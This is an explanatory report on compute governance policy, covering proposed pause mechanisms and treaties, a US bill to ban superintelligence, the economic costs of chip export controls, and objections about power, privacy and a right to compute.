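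The proposed "Compute Pause Button" would go further by giving governments a shared power to block large training runs. Ansari describes it as combining a registry with licences and limits built into chips. Developers could keep working until governments decided to use it. However, the chips it needs do not exist yet, and governments would have to agree in advance on who could trigger a pause. Ansari also describes a proposed Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear treaty, with an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

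Scher and colleagues outline gradual steps toward the treaty they propose. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information. Later, they would confidentially report the location and capacity of their data centres to each other every year, and give notice of very large training runs. They would test inspection methods before accepting binding limits. None of the early steps would slow AI development, but they would show whether the two governments kept small commitments before either had to rely on the other to follow the treaty.

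### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence by what it can do and gives no compute threshold. The definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not mention chips, but it says the United States should seek international agreements and use policies "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

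The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti reported that the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it.

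Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The wording makes this a fair worry, because today's models match people at a broad range of tasks. A developer would also struggle to know before training whether a new model would be illegal. Sanders's earlier bill, from March 2026, was easier to apply. It would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). That would have limited the growth of compute directly, but for harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

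The MIRI draft also defines superintelligence by its abilities, but does not require inspectors to measure them. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only need to prove how much compute the developer used.

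## What would restrictions cost, and who objects?

A worldwide cap on training would cost far more than an export rule, but nobody has tried such a cap, so nearly all the evidence on costs comes from export controls. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is the most useful case because businesses reacted within days. Many objections have little to do with sales, including fears that chip rules would concentrate power, expose private information or violate a right to use computers.

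### Lost sales and stalled data centres

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about 1.3% of the almost $1 trillion companies spend on AI infrastructure in a year. The figure combines cancellations with delays, which cost much less, since a data centre that gets its licence in February loses a few months of revenue rather than the whole contract.

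US chip restrictions have also affected bank lending. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though no one had reported a cancelled deal. Some lenders now want to see a US export licence before releasing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). This affects part of a $48 billion boom in lending to Southeast Asian data centres. Adding the value of delayed loans to that of delayed cloud contracts could count some projects twice, since both may be for the same data centre.

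Some of the lost business may already have been illegal. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. If each chip drew as much power as an H100, that would be over a million chips, far more than older estimates of smuggling. They base this partly on the average price of servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they think only AI servers could explain. If they are right, part of the fall in Southeast Asian trade is a result of the controls working as intended.

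The losses to legal business fall heavily on countries that had no say in the rule. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant there said that investors had become more selective but had not left. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". He also said that operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they use, to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have come into use anyway.

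NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the industry's case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argues that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also accepted that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, and that NVIDIA must comply with whatever policy the government sets. His written statement did not estimate lost sales or ask for the November rule to be repealed. The lack of a request for repeal does not mean NVIDIA is content with the rule, because the senators had called Huang to explain how NVIDIA's chips were reaching China, which made the hearing a bad time to ask for more exports.

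Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, puts a figure on the opportunity for companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, but they can take only as much of that market as they can supply. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimates that a million chips, nearly all H200s, would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make in 2026. That puts Chinese production at the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s, which would bring in $10 billion at $40,000 each. Even Khawam's higher estimate of 450,000 would bring in only $18 billion.

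NVIDIA's loss also depends on whether it has other buyers for the same chips. If American customers are waiting, NVIDIA can sell them the chips it cannot sell in China. The Institute for Progress studied whether making H200s for China would divert chips from American customers.

The same issue split the American industry in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to countries under an arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy the chips, supported it along with AI safety advocates, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. NVIDIA and the White House opposed it, and lawmakers left it out of that year's defence bill. NVIDIA said the act was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips, but if that is true, complying should have cost it little.

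### Uses of AI that would never happen

Export controls mostly change who gets the chips. A cap on chip production or on all large training runs would also leave the world with less AI, which could cost much more than lost sales. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10% of American GDP, and say it has grown so well partly because people rarely need permission to use a computer. If a broad licensing scheme reduced that sector's output by 1%, the United States would lose 0.1% of GDP, or roughly $30 billion a year. That is more than twice SemiAnalysis's figure for the November rule.

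The 1% is only an assumption, but it shows why the scope of a rule matters so much. Even a customer check with a high threshold could eventually cover a large part of the AI industry as companies use more compute. A ban on frontier training would leave existing models in use, so the loss would be whatever benefits better models would have added. No one can measure that loss in advance, and people who expect AI to cure diseases think it would be very large.

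### Concentration of power

A government that licenses chips gains power over everyone who needs them. It could refuse licences to its critics, or large companies could persuade it to write rules that keep out their competitors. Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but take both dangers seriously. They add that central records of who owns which chips would attract thieves.

Licences tend to favour large companies because part of the cost is the same for every applicant. At the rental price and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $520 million:

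**94 million H100-hours × $5.60 ≈ $520 million**

If the lawyers and auditors for a licence cost $1 million, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a $500 million training run but double the cost of a $1 million research project. A high threshold for requiring a licence therefore does little to favour large companies over small ones, while a low threshold could drive small developers out.

Rules can also favour companies by nationality. SemiAnalysis argued that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to help Google, Microsoft and Amazon against foreign cloud providers. The government never enforced that rule, but the November 2026 rule has a similar bias. It exempts buyers with American headquarters from the new licences in five countries (Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Google can therefore install chips in Malaysia without the US licence that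 a Malaysian company would need.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that five American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and that leaving those companies unregulated would not spread the chips around. A public authority could at least check how the companies use them. This is a good answer to people who worry mainly about corporate power but a poor one to those who worry about the state, especially after the US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026.

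### Who would be shut out

Universities have already lost most of their place in advanced AI to companies. Safety rules did not cause this, since hardly any limited the size of a university's cluster. A rule that started at 10^26 FLOP would not make things worse, because no university laboratory uses that much compute to train a model. But under MIRI's draft treaty, a department with 20 H100s would exceed the limit of 16 and would have to move them to a monitored data centre.

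Poorer countries have a stronger complaint, because some rules have excluded them on purpose. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the stated objective of the AI Diffusion Rule was to keep its middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. A country's tier did not depend on how carefully its developers worked, so the policy is hard to defend on safety grounds.

Compute governance could also widen access. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that helped produce the paper by Sastry and colleagues, mentions grants of compute and publicly owned data centres. People without chips can use other countries' models over the internet, but the supplier can cut them off, as happened to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

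### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring computer use could reveal a great deal about people, because they use computers for almost everything. The risk to individuals is small if a rule covers only companies that rent thousands of chips. But if the regulator also wanted to know who was using a finished model, it would be looking at ordinary people's conversations.

Companies worry more about their secrets. Frontier developers no longer publish how much compute they use, and at some of them only a few employees know. Sastry and colleagues point out that a leak from the regulator would show competitors and rival countries how much they would need to invest to copy a model. This could intensify a race that the rule was meant to calm. Cloud companies also keep quiet about where their data centres are and how they operate, partly for security.

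An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai makes the related complaint that American licence reviews of foreign data centres would require applicants to disclose their business model, the customers who rent their chips and even the architecture of the models, while giving them little information in return. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in criticising American controls, but a European company competing with American ones might be just as unwilling to give the US government this information.

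Cloud providers' records can reveal a probable large training run without exposing code or data, but they cannot show whether a developer ran a particular safety test. For such checks, Sastry and colleagues hope that new hardware and software could show the regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspectors have developed a similar tool, called an information barrier, which confirms facts about a warhead without revealing its design. Until an equivalent for frontier training is ready, a regulator who wants to know more than how much computing a company did will have to see some of the company's secrets.

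### Is there a right to compute?

Opponents of limits on computing can appeal to several parts of the US Constitution. Under the First Amendment, they can argue that people express ideas in code, so a limit on running code is a limit on speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require an export licence to publish it. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government could regulate what the code does under a less demanding test.

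A limit on large training runs would probably face the less demanding test, because it applies to any program of that size, whatever ideas the program expresses. A ban on publishing model weights or research would be much easier to challenge. This argument is therefore stronger against proposals to restrict AI research than against proposals to restrict chips.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. An owner who needs a licence for one kind of work can still use the chips for everything else, so a claim for compensation would be weak. The claim would be much stronger if the government confiscated the chips, and compensating owners for 100,000 H100s at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, but courts have long allowed routine inspections of some closely regulated industries.

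Some states have gone further than the Constitution in protecting computing. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025. MultiState was then tracking 986 AI bills across the 50 states, according to its *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board, according to Pluribus News. He wanted to show that Montana had gone "the opposite way of most states". Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* quotes supporters' description of a computer as "a technological extension of the human capacity to think", which would make limiting computers close to limiting thought.

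The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to compute on property and free expression. State and local authorities may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Such interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The bill's title, as listed in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, also includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", so its supporters saw at least some safety rules as compatible with the right.

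Even with these exceptions, the law has made local officials hesitate. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

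In 2025, lawmakers in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota were considering right-to-compute laws like Montana's, while a bill in Idaho had failed in committee, according to Gizmodo. These laws would do little to stop the chip restrictions that matter most for safety, because a state cannot override federal law. The federal Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require the same export licence from a company in Montana as from one in California. But a right-to-compute law could stop a state from passing its own version of California's SB 53 or from refusing permission for a large data centre.

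### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against the abuse of compute governance. The last column shows what each one leaves unresolved.

| Guardrail | Objections it helps to meet | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale AI and non-AI computing | Economic cost, access for universities and small firms, personal privacy | Better algorithms push the limit down |
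| Use methods that protect privacy | Privacy, trade secrets | Regulators cannot yet check safety tests this way |
| Use compute controls only for harms so large that penalties afterwards would be too late | Uses of AI that would never happen, constitutional objections | People disagree about how likely such harms are |
| Review rules and thresholds at least once a year | Outdated rules that burden harmless work | Frequent changes make it hard to plan a data centre |
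| Write legal safeguards into the rules, such as public consultation, whistleblower protection and independent inspectors | Concentration of power, abuse by officials | Foreign countries get no vote |

Excluding small-scale and non-AI computing does the most to limit the burden of restrictions, because it exempts most people from the rules. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence contrasts these chips with the GPU in a PlayStation 5 and with a small academic cluster, neither of which Sastry and colleagues want to regulate.

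A rule for large clusters would directly affect very few GPU owners, although the share can only be estimated roughly because no one publishes a count of them. Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations were ordering more than 1,000 AI chips for months at a time. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles, each with a GPU. If the number of organisations has since grown tenfold, to 1,000, the rule would directly affect about one GPU owner in 80,000, or 0.001%, counting only those consoles. The true share is smaller, because hundreds of millions of other people own PCs with GPUs. The rule would also cover most of the world's AI compute, so it would indirectly affect far more people through the services they use.

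This guardrail becomes harder to keep as algorithms improve, because the largest cluster a government can safely leave unsupervised shrinks. If it shrank to a few chips, the rule would cover small laboratories and eventually gamers, and the objections about privacy, access and rights would be much stronger. Sastry and colleagues say governments may then need to rely more on tools other than compute governance. MIRI's draft treaty instead sets a very low limit, because its supporters consider the danger grave enough to justify the intrusion.

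### What the public thinks

Most Americans support limits on chip sales to China. A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December 2026 asked about this in two ways. The table gives the questions as reported in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

| Question | For limits | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should chip trade policy put preventing a Chinese military advantage in advanced AI ahead of letting American firms sell abroad? | 64% | 24% |
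| Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China? | 57% | 36% |

Support was seven points higher when the question mentioned a military threat. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act, told an audience that over 60% of Americans did not want to send the highest-end chips to China, but the figure for the question about those chips was 57%.

Neither question concerned limits on American companies, and support for denying chips to China does not imply support for such limits. Someone might want to deny chips to China so that American companies can build more powerful AI first. The Broadview petition shows that some Americans oppose data centres near their homes, but they complained about water and electricity rather than dangerous models.

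At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with NVIDIA's chief executive, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home and that the public agreed with her. But whatever people thought about regulating AI in general, she said, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, likewise said that both parties were "of one mind" on national security. He also spoke of winning the AI race, which is hard to reconcile with limiting how fast American companies can develop AI.
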